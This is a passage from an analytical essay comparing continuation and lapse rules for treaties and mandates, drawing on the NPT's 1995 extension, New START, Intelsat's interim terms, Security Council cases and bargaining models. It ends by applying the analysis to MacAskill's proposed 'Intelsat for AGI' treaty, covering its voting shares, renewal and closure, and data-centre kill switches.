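The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, found a way to avoid the vote. On 11 May the parties accepted, without a ballot, that a majority for indefinite extension existed, and decided that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. This wording let states that disliked the result accept it without voting for it, roughly as the words "call upon" had done in the Rhodesia resolution of 1979. Rauf and Johnson report in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* that 174 of the 178 parties at the time took part in the decision. North Korea attended the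 conference but had declared two days earlier that it would take no part in adopting decisions.

### What the other states got in return

Dhanapala had tied the extension to two other decisions in what ACRONYM describes as a "politically binding package". One strengthened the five-yearly reviews, with preparatory meetings in the years before each conference. The other set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, an early treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear states to reduce their arsenals. To secure Arab support, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

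The nuclear states had also made concessions in the weeks before the conference. Britain announced that it would withdraw its nuclear free-fall bombs by the end of 1998. Britain and France dropped their demand that the test ban exempt safety tests. On 11 April the Security Council adopted a resolution with new security assurances for states without nuclear weapons. The timing strongly suggests that the approaching vote prompted at least some of these steps.

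Critics complain that the states without nuclear weapons gave up this source of pressure for unenforceable promises. Later events partly support them. China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the decision, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. States signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, keeping the promise that had a date, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on a ban on producing weapons material have not got under way. The Middle East has no nuclear-free zone, and a dispute over it helped to prevent agreement at the 2015 review conference.

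However, the leverage these states lost was weaker than the complaint implies. ACRONYM writes that many of them both wanted and feared the power to topple the treaty. Their own safety depended on their neighbours not building bombs, so a lapse would have hurt them, much as it would have hurt France and Russia when they threatened to let the Oil-for-Food Programme lapse. They would also have needed about ninety votes to carry out the threat, and the great powers had just divided them easily at the 1995 conference.

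With a 25-year period, the next vote would have come in 2020. It might have brought another round of concessions like those of April 1995, or it might have failed at a time of bad relations between the nuclear powers. The Mexican or Bunn version would have kept some pressure on those powers at lower risk, because the treaty would have stayed in force even if a conference failed. That seems a better deal than the one the non-aligned states accepted, though it is far from certain that the nuclear powers would have agreed to it.

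Indefinite extension did not remove each party's right to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and the treaty continued for everyone else.

### New START: one extension and no more

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had a much stricter time limit. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and entered into force in February 2011 for a term of ten years. The two governments could extend it only once, by up to five years. They agreed to do so in early 2021, days before it would have expired.

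In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START but said that it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. No formal agreement followed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed no second extension, so prolonging it would have required a new agreement, and a new treaty would have needed the approval of two thirds of the American Senate.

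In 1995 a majority of the NPT's parties could make the treaty permanent, an option that New START did not include. Because New START had only two parties, either could also veto its renewal in 2021. A continuation rule would not have fully protected the treaty, because either side could still end it by withdrawing on three months' notice. The United States withdrew from two arms control treaties of unlimited duration, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

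Still, withdrawal requires a government to act and to give reasons. Russia could have withdrawn from New START in 2023 but suspended its participation instead. Without an end date, the treaty would quite possibly still be formally in force. Its value would be limited, since inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, but the two governments would have a framework to return to.

### Intelsat's interim terms

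In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a global system with other countries. On 20 August 1964 a group of mostly Western governments opened an interim agreement for signature in Washington. They could not yet settle how to run the system permanently, and the American government wanted satellites in orbit quickly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States got favourable terms for the moment in exchange for a promise to negotiate again.

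Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the founders had based on expected use. The American share was about 61%. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but also reports that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. New members could take at most 17% of the total, which would have cut a 60.1% share to 49.9%, so a starting figure of about 61% fits better.) COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system.

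The voting rules are in Article V of the treaty, which Britain published as Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The governing committee had to try to act unanimously, and voted if it could not:

| Type of decision | Votes needed | What this meant with the American share at 61% |
|---|---|---|
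| Ordinary matters | A majority of the votes cast | The United States could decide alone, if enough other members attended |
| Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, charges, large contracts and launches | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | The United States and 12.5 of the other members' 39 points |
| Some of those matters, for the first satellites, after sixty days without a decision | The largest member's votes plus 8.5 | The United States and 8.5 of the other members' 39 points |

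On the listed matters the United States had a veto, because the other members together had far fewer votes than the threshold. The other members could block a decision only if those with more than 26.5 of their 39 points refused to support it. After sixty days the threshold fell, and blocking a decision took more than 30.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so with their support the United States could then overrule every European member. The lower threshold applied only to the programme for achieving global coverage, where delay would have harmed the American government most. Forethought reports, however, that the committee took most decisions unanimously.

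### What would have happened without permanent terms

Article IX required the committee to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The governments promised to seek permanent terms as soon as practicable, "with a view to" their entry into force by 1 January 1970.

Under Article XV, none of these dates ended the interim agreement, which stayed in effect until the permanent terms entered into force. If the members had never agreed, the interim terms would have continued indefinitely, including the American majority and COMSAT's role as manager. The Philippine Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) also contains a companion agreement among the telecommunications operators, which was to last as long as the main one.

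The United States therefore had the least to fear from a deadlock. The other members had a promise of new terms but no way to enforce it. They could leave on three months' notice, but they would have had to settle their share of existing contracts and would have lost their say in the only global system. A sunset clause on 1 January 1970 would have put more pressure on the American government, but it would also have left the members without agreed rules for jointly owned satellites that were already carrying their telephone calls.

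### The talks of 1969–1971

The American government did not use its advantage to stall. It submitted a paper on permanent terms, included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, as early as October 1967. The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969.

The talks took far longer than the 1964 timetable allowed. A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to narrow the proposals. At a second conference in February and March 1970, Australia and Japan proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The last conference opened on 14 April 1971 and agreed on a text in May. Governments could sign the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) from 20 August.

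The permanent agreement needed the approval of two thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two thirds of the investment shares. The United States still held more than half of the shares, so it could have blocked the new terms indefinitely and kept its privileges, which amounted to a reverse veto. It did not use this veto, and the agreement entered into force in February 1973, three years after the target date. The interim terms had lasted eight and a half years, during which Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969.

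Under the new terms no member could have more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Each state had one vote in the assembly, and a board with weighted votes ran the organisation. To decide matters of substance, the board needed either at least four members with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of its members, whatever their share. The United States could block the first route by itself but not the second. This was close to what Caron later proposed for the Security Council, because a large enough majority could overrule the strongest member.

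### Why the United States gave up its majority

The United States had entered the interim agreement expecting to lose votes later. Forethought writes that the American government knew the permanent terms would probably be less favourable and accepted this to get started quickly. Under the interim agreement, it had also committed to permanent terms that would give all parties an opportunity to help determine general policy and protect the money members had invested. Breaking this commitment would have damaged its standing with the allies whose cooperation it wanted.

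The United States also needed those allies to run the system. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations and telephone networks on their territory. Much of the American purpose was political. The Kennedy administration wanted to win over developing countries in competition with the Soviet Union, and an organisation under visible and permanent American control would have served that aim badly. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, but it remained small.

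By then the United States had gained much of what it could from control. COMSAT had chosen the design with the committee, placed the main contracts and built a global network. Most remaining decisions were about expansion and charges, on which the American government and its partners often wanted similar things. European governments were also in a better position than in 1964, when they had considered a rival system and concluded that they lacked the technology. France and West Germany were now developing their own satellite, and the permanent agreement included a procedure for members that wanted separate systems.

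It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered, and Forethought, the main source for them here, has an interest in presenting Intelsat as a success. But the treaty text clearly did not compel the United States to accept a smaller share, and it set no date on which the old terms would end if the United States refused. The other members depended on the American government continuing to value their cooperation more than its majority, as it did between 1969 and 1973.

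## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the table, blocking means refusing to end or change a mandate under a continuation rule, and refusing to renew it under a lapse rule.

| Case | Default rule | Who could block | Effect of blocking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia sanctions, 1979 | Continuation | Any permanent member | The sanctions would have stayed in force | Nobody blocked, and the Council ended them |
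| Iraq embargo, 1990–2003 | Continuation | Any permanent member; Britain and the United States threatened to | The embargo stayed in force | The Council lifted it after the 2003 invasion |
| Oil-for-Food Programme, 1996–2003 | Lapse | Any permanent member | Relief would have ended and the embargo remained | The Council kept renewing it |
| North Korea sanctions, since 2006 | Continuation | Any permanent member | The sanctions stay in force | Still in force |
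| North Korea panel, 2024 | Lapse | Any permanent member; Russia did | The panel ended | Eleven countries set up their own team |
| Mali sanctions and panel, 2023 | Lapse | Any permanent member; Russia did | Both ended | Neither returned |
| Sanctions relief for Iran, 2015–2025 | Continuation, then lapse thirty days after a notice | After a notice, any permanent member or any seven members | The old sanctions return | Nine members rejected further relief; Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned |
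| Iran panel, 2026 | Lapse | Any permanent member; Russia and China did | The panel's mandate ended | The panel never had any members |
| Kosovo missions, since 1999 | Continuation | Any permanent member | The missions stay | Still there after 27 years |
| Cyprus force, since 1964 | Lapse | Any permanent member | The force would have left | Renewed for more than 60 years |
| Lebanon force, 2025 | Lapse | Any permanent member; the United States threatened to | The force would have lost its mandate within days | One final extension |
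| Western Sahara mission, 2026 | Lapse | Any permanent member; Russia did | The mission ended | No replacement |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia, since 2014 | Lapse | Any EU member | The sanctions would have ended | Always renewed, sometimes after concessions |
| EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, since 2025 | Continuation | 13 members, or four with over 35% of the population | The freeze continues | In force, with a court case pending |
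| NPT, 1995 | Disputed | Only a group large enough to deny a majority | Unclear | Made permanent |
| New START, 2021 | Lapse | Either party | The treaty would have ended | Extended once, then expired in 2026 |
| Intelsat's interim terms, 1964–1973 | Continuation | The United States | The interim terms would have continued | Permanent terms replaced them |

Russia vetoed renewals in four of these cases, but no government had to cast a veto to keep a mandate that continued by default. Opponents of the Iraq embargo and the Kosovo mission apparently never called a vote on ending them.

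The sample is skewed, since most of these cases are well known because a member blocked something or threatened to. The Council renews most of its missions and expert panels without a serious fight. The table therefore makes lapse rules look more dangerous than they usually are.

### How a default works without a veto

The standard model of bargaining against a default comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In this model, an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a preset level, which economists call the reversion point.

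Suppose the deciding voter would like a school to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection means spending $8 million, the voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If rejection means closing the school, the voter will accept anything up to $20 million. An official who wants a large budget can therefore get more money when rejection would be worse for the voter, even though the voter's preferences and the voting rule are the same in both cases.

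Before 1987, Oregon school districts held votes on local taxes in which rejection often meant that the tax brought in little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the change sharply limited officials' ability to use the threat of a low fallback to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is good evidence that a default affects outcomes, though school voters can't bargain with officials the way governments bargain with each other.

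The model carries over to mandates, except that both sides can now refuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0 means no mandate and 1 means a full mandate, with broad powers and plenty of staff. Two governments hold vetoes, a supporter whose ideal is 0.8 and a sceptic whose ideal is 0.3. Each is less satisfied the further the result is from its ideal, and accepts a proposal only if it likes it at least as well as the default.

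Under a continuation rule, an existing mandate at 0.9 is 0.1 away from the supporter's ideal, so the supporter accepts anything from 0.7 to 0.9. The mandate is 0.6 away from the sceptic's ideal, so the sceptic accepts anything from 0 to 0.9. They can agree only on a mandate between 0.7 and 0.9.

Under a lapse rule the default is 0, which is 0.8 from the supporter's ideal and 0.3 from the sceptic's. The supporter therefore prefers any mandate to none, but the sceptic accepts nothing above 0.6. They can agree only on a mandate between 0 and 0.6.

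| Default | Supporter accepts | Sceptic accepts | Both accept | Result if the supporter proposes | Result if the sceptic proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate continues at 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mandate lapses to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The supporter's worst result under the continuation rule (0.7) is better than its best result under the lapse rule (0.6). Both governments have a veto under either rule, and neither needs to cast it.

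But their vetoes are not equally useful. Under the continuation rule, the sceptic gains nothing by threatening to block a cut, because it wants the cut. The supporter likewise gains nothing by threatening to block a renewal under the lapse rule, because it would rather have a small mandate than none. A veto gives a government bargaining power only if it minds the default less than the other side does. This is why France's veto gave it little power in the talks on Lebanon, where it wanted the force to stay and the United States did not.

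### When today's mandate becomes tomorrow's default

Under a continuation rule, whatever the parties agree becomes the default for the next negotiation. Ingberman (1985), in *Running against the status quo*, studied a series of referendums in which each approved budget became the fallback for the next vote, and assumed that voters did not look ahead. Governments usually do, and looking ahead can make them refuse a change they would otherwise want.

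Suppose the mandate stands at 0.3, the sceptic's ideal, and a crisis moves that ideal to 0.7 for one year. If the two governments raise the mandate to 0.7, the sceptic gains 0.4 that year. After the crisis, its ideal returns to 0.3, but the default is now 0.7 and the supporter will not accept anything lower, so the sceptic loses 0.4 in each following year. It breaks even after one calm year and is worse off from the second. If it expects the calm to last, it should therefore refuse the increase, even though both governments want it during the crisis.

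Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper analyse far-sighted bargaining of this kind in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) and find that concern about the next default can make the parties' conflict worse than their current wishes would suggest. An end date on the increase removes the problem, because the mandate goes back to 0.3 after the crisis unless both governments agree otherwise. Their finding is a more exact version of Galbraith's point that the reverse veto makes members wary of adopting resolutions. It also helps to explain why Russia and China could let the Gaza resolution through with an end date.

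The end date has its own drawback. If a mandate stands at 0.5 under a continuation rule, neither government can move it, because any change makes one of them worse off. Under a lapse rule, the sceptic can use any deadline to push the same mandate down to 0.3. A mission or panel that has to plan several years ahead may prefer a mandate that nobody can improve to one that can shrink every year.

### What the example leaves out

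A sudden end can do more harm than the lack of a mandate, since soldiers have to leave and the people who relied on them have little time to prepare. Suppose an abrupt lapse makes the sceptic worse off by a further 0.2. The sceptic then accepts anything up to 0.8, and the supporter can get everything it wants. France and Russia were in roughly this position over the Oil-for-Food Programme, which they kept renewing despite their objections to the embargo.

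A known end date can also change behaviour before it arrives. Galbraith gives the example of an authorisation to use force that ends sixty days after someone triggers its termination. The countries using force might escalate sharply to finish in time. A government that wanted less violence might therefore prefer threatening to end the mandate to actually ending it.

Some governments want no mandate at all. If the sceptic's ideal is 0, no smaller or weaker version of the mandate will win its vote under a lapse rule, though it might still vote for the mandate in exchange for something unrelated. In 2002 the United States dropped its opposition to the police mission in Bosnia after the Council exempted American peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. By 2024 Russia probably came close to wanting no mandate for the North Korea panel, and the other members had little to offer that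 it valued more than ending the panel.

The model also predicts that two governments will always agree if some result suits both better than the default. Mali and Western Sahara are counterexamples, because in each case both rival drafts would have kept something in place, yet nothing survived. One reason is that the members were bargaining over more than one thing, such as sanctions and the monitors who reported on them, which don't fit on a single scale. Another is that giving way once can invite the same threat the following year. In Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), the proposer can exploit a series of votes, for instance by starting with a high proposal and then lowering it, but Russia put forward its Mali draft hours before the vote and refused to discuss another.

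In the model, the parties compare each renewal with having no mandate. In practice, diplomats often start from last year's text out of habit and discuss changes to it, which makes last year's mandate the real default. The lapse rule then works much like a continuation rule until a member decides to stop treating renewal as routine, which happened to the North Korea panel after fourteen renewals.

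A default matters only if people act on it. The Russian central bank's assets are mostly at one Belgian company that has to obey EU law, so the freeze needs little further enforcement. Sanctions on Iran need almost two hundred governments to apply them. Russia and China do not accept that they are bound by these sanctions, so they have less reason to make concessions to get them lifted. A lapse rule can fail in the same way, because no Security Council vote could have stopped the United States and its allies from setting up their own team to monitor North Korea.

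### Mandates that pile up without a veto

The General Assembly is a useful comparison because each of its 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. Mandates there also continue after they have served their purpose, which suggests that the reverse veto is not the main reason open-ended mandates last too long.

In March 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched a reform programme called UN80, which included a review of mandates. His *Mandate implementation review* (2025) counts nearly 4,000 resolutions and other documents that United Nations bodies cite as mandates in their 2026 programme and peacekeeping budgets. More than 85% of them contain no instructions on review or termination. Guterres gives peacekeeping missions as the main exception.

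Over 30% of the subjects of Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still subjects of resolutions in 2024. Guterres told the Assembly that "effective reviews are the exception, not the rule", according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025).

The 85% covers the Security Council and other bodies as well as the Assembly, and a long-lived mandate is not necessarily useless. The report notes that repeated discussion can build agreement, and it does not judge the merits of any mandate. Still, something other than the veto must explain much of the accumulation. The most likely explanation is that ending a mandate takes work. Somebody has to draft a resolution, offend the governments that value the mandate, and collect votes, while any one member would save very little.

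The Assembly also prefers to decide by consensus, which gives a determined minority more power to obstruct than the rules suggest. Arab News' *As new session opens at UN, outgoing and incoming leaders warn* reports that Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's outgoing president in September 2026, said its last session had been at a crossroads over whether a handful of states could effectively veto consensus. She said members had pushed resolutions through anyway, although only a few processes ended in consensus.

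Guterres proposed that new resolutions include expiry clauses, as an earlier Assembly resolution had recommended. His own evidence gives some reason to doubt that the clauses would achieve much. The Assembly returns to many subjects every year or two, so it already has regular occasions to drop them. But since 2010 more than half of its resolutions on recurring subjects have been extremely or very similar to the previous version. The report describes a "mandate 'inertia'", a tendency to renew by default even where the instructions for review are clear.

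Expiry dates would also create a lot of work. If all 4,000 mandates ran out every five years, members would have to renew or drop about 800 a year. The Assembly adopted 317 resolutions in its whole 2025–2026 session, according to Arab News. The workload would be lower in practice, since many of the 4,000 documents are probably successive versions of the same mandate and members could renew them in groups. But even 400 a year would leave little time to examine each one.

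### What the Assembly decided

On 31 March 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/251, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations*, which kept the continuation rule. Under paragraph 20, mandates "remain valid until fully implemented or expired", unless members decide otherwise. Members agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates, ideally with reviews every three to five years, but to add retirement clauses only "as appropriate". If a review ends without a decision, the mandate continues, as the Iraq embargo did.

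The vote was 168 to 4, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia voted against. Two years earlier, Russia had wanted a sunset clause on the North Korea sanctions, but its vote here is weak evidence of its view on end dates because the resolution covers so much.

Members still disagree about the default. At a meeting on 2 June 2026, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked to keep the "general rule" that mandates remain valid. The European Union replied that members create mandates "to achieve agreed objectives, not to exist indefinitely". Both quotations come from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*.

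Developing countries hold a majority in the Assembly, so they could win most renewal votes. They are more likely worried that each renewal would reopen the text and the funding, and that small delegations could not keep up with hundreds of negotiations. The Group of Least Developed Countries warned at the same meeting against using reviews to weaken mandates of special importance to it.

In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union asked in May for a standard clause under which members would decide at a set session whether to continue, modify or retire a mandate. This would force a discussion, but the mandate would apparently still continue if members reached no decision. The working group's chairs issued model clauses on 29 May. In the September *Progress Report by the Co-Chairs of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, Brattested and Wallace (2026) described the model clauses as "reference tools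 rather than rigid formats". They also plan trial reviews by groups of volunteer states. The working group has until April 2027 to finish.

The Assembly exempted several kinds of mandate from the review of existing mandates, including those that create institutions and those that concern ongoing political situations with implications for peace and security. One speaker in the United Nations' *Informal Ad hoc Working Group on UN80 initiative* said that reviewing politically sensitive mandates could upset "delicate diplomatic balances". That concern is understandable, but the choice of default rule matters most for the exempted mandates.

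### The best case for a continuation rule

Some mandates protect people from the governments that would have to renew them. The *UN80 WS2 Joint NGO Submission* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights, asks the Assembly to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions". A monitor that does its job well makes enemies, and an end date gives them a set time to try to block its renewal.

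A mandate that needs renewal can end even where no state has a veto. In October 2021 the Human Rights Council, where each member has one vote, decided 21 to 18 against renewing the mandate of the experts investigating abuses in Yemen's war. Saudi Arabia, whose conduct in the war the experts had criticised, had reportedly lobbied against renewal.

A body that keeps a mandate too long can correct the mistake at its next meeting, but a body that loses a good one may not be able to rebuild it, because the staff have left, the soldiers have gone home and the other side has adjusted. End dates are also risky in agreements between rivals, for the reason Bunn gave about the NPT.

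But this argument depends on the body being able to correct its mistakes, and a single reverse veto can prevent that for a decade or more. The case for continuation is therefore strongest when a large majority can end the mandate over the objections of one or two members, as Caron's modified voting clause would have allowed and the EU's freeze on Russian assets nearly allows. Under such a rule, a small minority can neither end the mandate nor keep it in force.

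### The best case for a lapse rule

Authority over other people needs consent, and consent given in one year is poor evidence of consent ten years later. Under a continuation rule, objectors must organise a majority to end a power, while under a lapse rule, those who want to keep using it must justify it again. The lapse rule seems better for embargoes, military force and foreign administration. The United States and Britain still relied on Resolution 678 in 2003, which shows the danger of granting such powers without an end date.

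An end date can also make a stronger mandate possible. Galbraith points out that a permanent member with doubts may accept tougher terms if it has a way out later, and the crisis example above shows why. A strong two-year mandate should therefore perhaps be compared with a weak mandate, or none, rather than with a permanent one.

Galbraith notes that people who run a mandate and want it renewed may also pay close attention to the concerns of every permanent member. This is a benefit when the mandate is for a military force that could easily exceed its instructions, but a serious drawback when it is for a panel that investigates breaches of sanctions, such as the one on North Korea.

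Two changes would remove much of the danger. The first is to let a majority renew the mandate without a veto, as the NPT's parties could in 1995. One government could then not end a mandate that nearly everyone else wanted, the way Russia ended Mali's. The second is to include a wind-down period in the original mandate, so that a failed renewal leads to an orderly withdrawal instead of a sudden one. France had to negotiate such a period for the Lebanon force under threat of a veto, and the Western Sahara mission had no such period.

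## Who could renew or close the proposed "Intelsat for AGI"

A joint AGI body is a proposed organisation through which several governments would jointly develop and control AGI. As of December 2026, no government appears to have proposed one. The nearest official proposal came that September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). An oversight body would check what companies build rather than develop AGI itself.

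Other official plans were less like the proposed "Intelsat for AGI". Britain intended to broker a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). In October the United States and sixteen other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). But in September President Trump had told the United Nations that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in, as Stan reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). An American offer of joint control therefore looked unlikely.

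The philosopher Will MacAskill set out a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its core idea as giving other governments influence over a few decisions while leaving the United States in charge from day to day.

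MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought does not plan to continue the work. In a footnote to the newsletter version of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The draft is still a useful test case because it contains voting shares, a list of important decisions and a date.

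### An interim treaty without a fallback

MacAskill's draft calls the arrangement interim. Members promise to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest, so the five-year limit matters only if AGI arrives before 2040. If members disagree about whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides. The draft does not say who appoints the committee, and the appointment is not among the decisions that need more than a simple majority, so the United States could probably choose the people who decide when the five years begin.

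MacAskill's draft has no clause on what happens if the members miss the deadline, and none on withdrawal or closure. Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement had clauses on both a missed deadline and withdrawal. The draft repeats Intelsat's promise of better terms later but omits the provision for what would happen if those terms were not agreed.

General treaty law fills part of the gap. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent, and a party normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under these rules, the interim terms would continue after the deadline, because the members have promised new terms but have not agreed that the old ones expire. A member that wanted to leave could argue that terms that can last forever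 are not interim. The first reading seems stronger, but the members might have to negotiate without knowing which was right, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995.

Continuation also fits poorly with MacAskill's aim of avoiding locking in major decisions where possible. A companion note in the series argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and that its governance should therefore be "explicitly interim". Terms that stay in force until the United States agrees to change them could last indefinitely, even if they are called interim.

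### Who can win a vote

The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Votes follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% |
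| Non-founding members, including companies, which buy it in stages | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. China could join as a non-founding member.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, according to the main text of the note, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, how to enforce the rules and whether to amend the treaty.

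A major decision needs almost 67 points, and the holders other than the United States have 48 between them, so the United States alone can block one. A major decision also needs two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so any four founders can block one too.

The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, a third of a point more than a major decision requires, so they can pass one without other countries' support only if none of them dissents. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of about 1.9% each, the United States and five of them would satisfy the founder condition. They would have only 61.4% of the votes, however, and would need another 5.3 points from other countries. Non-founders hold at most 33%, a third of a point too little to block a decision by themselves.

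These results depend on the wording in the note's main text. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders. Under that rule, four of the smaller founders would hold about 7.5% of the votes and would need almost 26 percentage points more from other countries to block a decision. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill describes the rule for major decisions as a meaningful constraint on American power.

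It is also unclear how to count the votes. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the draft does not settle whether their shares still count in the total. Nor is it clear that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of those countries would not be members. The American share could therefore be any of these:

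| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | Points that vote | American share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States reaches two thirds of the votes once 22 of the 100 points carry no votes, since its 52 points are two thirds of the remaining 78. That could happen on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%. The American government could then amend the treaty alone under the appendix's wording, but would still need five other founders under the main text.

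### Closing the body or letting it run on

The list of major decisions does not include closing the organisation, renewing its mandate or setting its budget. If members treated closure and renewal as ordinary decisions, the United States could make either by itself, and the default rule would matter as little as it does for the Board of Peace, whose chairman alone decides on renewal. Even if closure needed a larger majority, the United States could apparently vote to stop funding the work.

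The other founders would probably argue that renewing and closing the organisation both amend the treaty and are therefore major decisions. If they won that argument, the United States or any four founders could keep the organisation going under a continuation rule or end it under a lapse rule.

Suppose that at each vote every founder independently has a 10% chance of wanting the body to end, and that the remaining countries provide any missing votes. Under a lapse rule, renewal needs the support of the United States and at least five of the other eight founders, and the chance of getting it is about 90%. Almost all the risk of failure comes from the United States, since the chance that four or more of the other eight want to end the body is only about 0.5%. If every founder had a veto, the chance of renewal would be 0.9^9, or about 39%. Under a continuation rule, a vote to close the body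 would succeed about 0.004% of the time.

The smaller founders matter more when many of them are unhappy. If each had a 50% chance of wanting out and the United States was certain to vote for renewal, renewal would have about a 36% chance of passing. That figure treats the founders' decisions as independent, which they probably would not be. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, which would give the eight small shareholders something close to a second veto.

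The American government would gain most from a continuation rule. It would keep 52% of the equity and control of ordinary decisions for as long as it refused new terms. The other founders would be like Intelsat's smaller members, who had a promise they could not enforce.

Forethought reports that American negotiators in 1964 wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible, and that both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States later gave up its majority. Forethought points out that the American government may be less willing to make the same trade for AGI if its dominance grows over time. That dominance would quite possibly grow, at least for a while, if AI systems speed up AI research, so the Intelsat precedent is weakest in the situation the proposed treaty is meant to manage.

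A lapse rule would not necessarily favour the other founders, even though the United States would have to win their votes again. A threat to let the body lapse works only for a government that could accept the result. The contractors would probably be American companies, since MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. If the organisation ended, the American government could continue alone, unlike New Zealand's.

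The partners' best source of leverage in response is their hold over chipmaking, mainly through the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories need. That leverage is probably greatest before the founders sign. Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on its partners if it built up its own chipmaking industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI. Both might be true five years after AGI.

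If the organisation lapsed, it could be unclear whether members were still bound by their promise not to train models that use more than 10^27 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) without its approval. If the promise survived, nobody could give permission. If it ended too, each member could start its own project, and the race that the treaty was meant to prevent would resume. The draft should decide separately whether the organisation continues and whether the training limit does, as the Security Council did, for better or worse, with the sanctions on North Korea and the panel that monitored them.

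### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's plan also gives the founders physical safeguards that do not depend on any vote. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. These are meant to prevent the American government from taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

With these switches, any one founder could stop the work without persuading anyone else. New Zealand might hold 2% of the equity and be unable to block any decision, yet it could shut down the computers. This power resembles the Iran snapback but has fewer limits, because MacAskill's draft sets no conditions for using the switch and requires no delay.

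The note doesn't specify whether a switch would turn the machines off or destroy them. If it only turned them off, the United States could presumably restart the half on its own territory. If it destroyed them, each founder could wreck an extremely expensive asset, since MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. Either way, the treaty would remain in force, and members would still need permission to train large models elsewhere.

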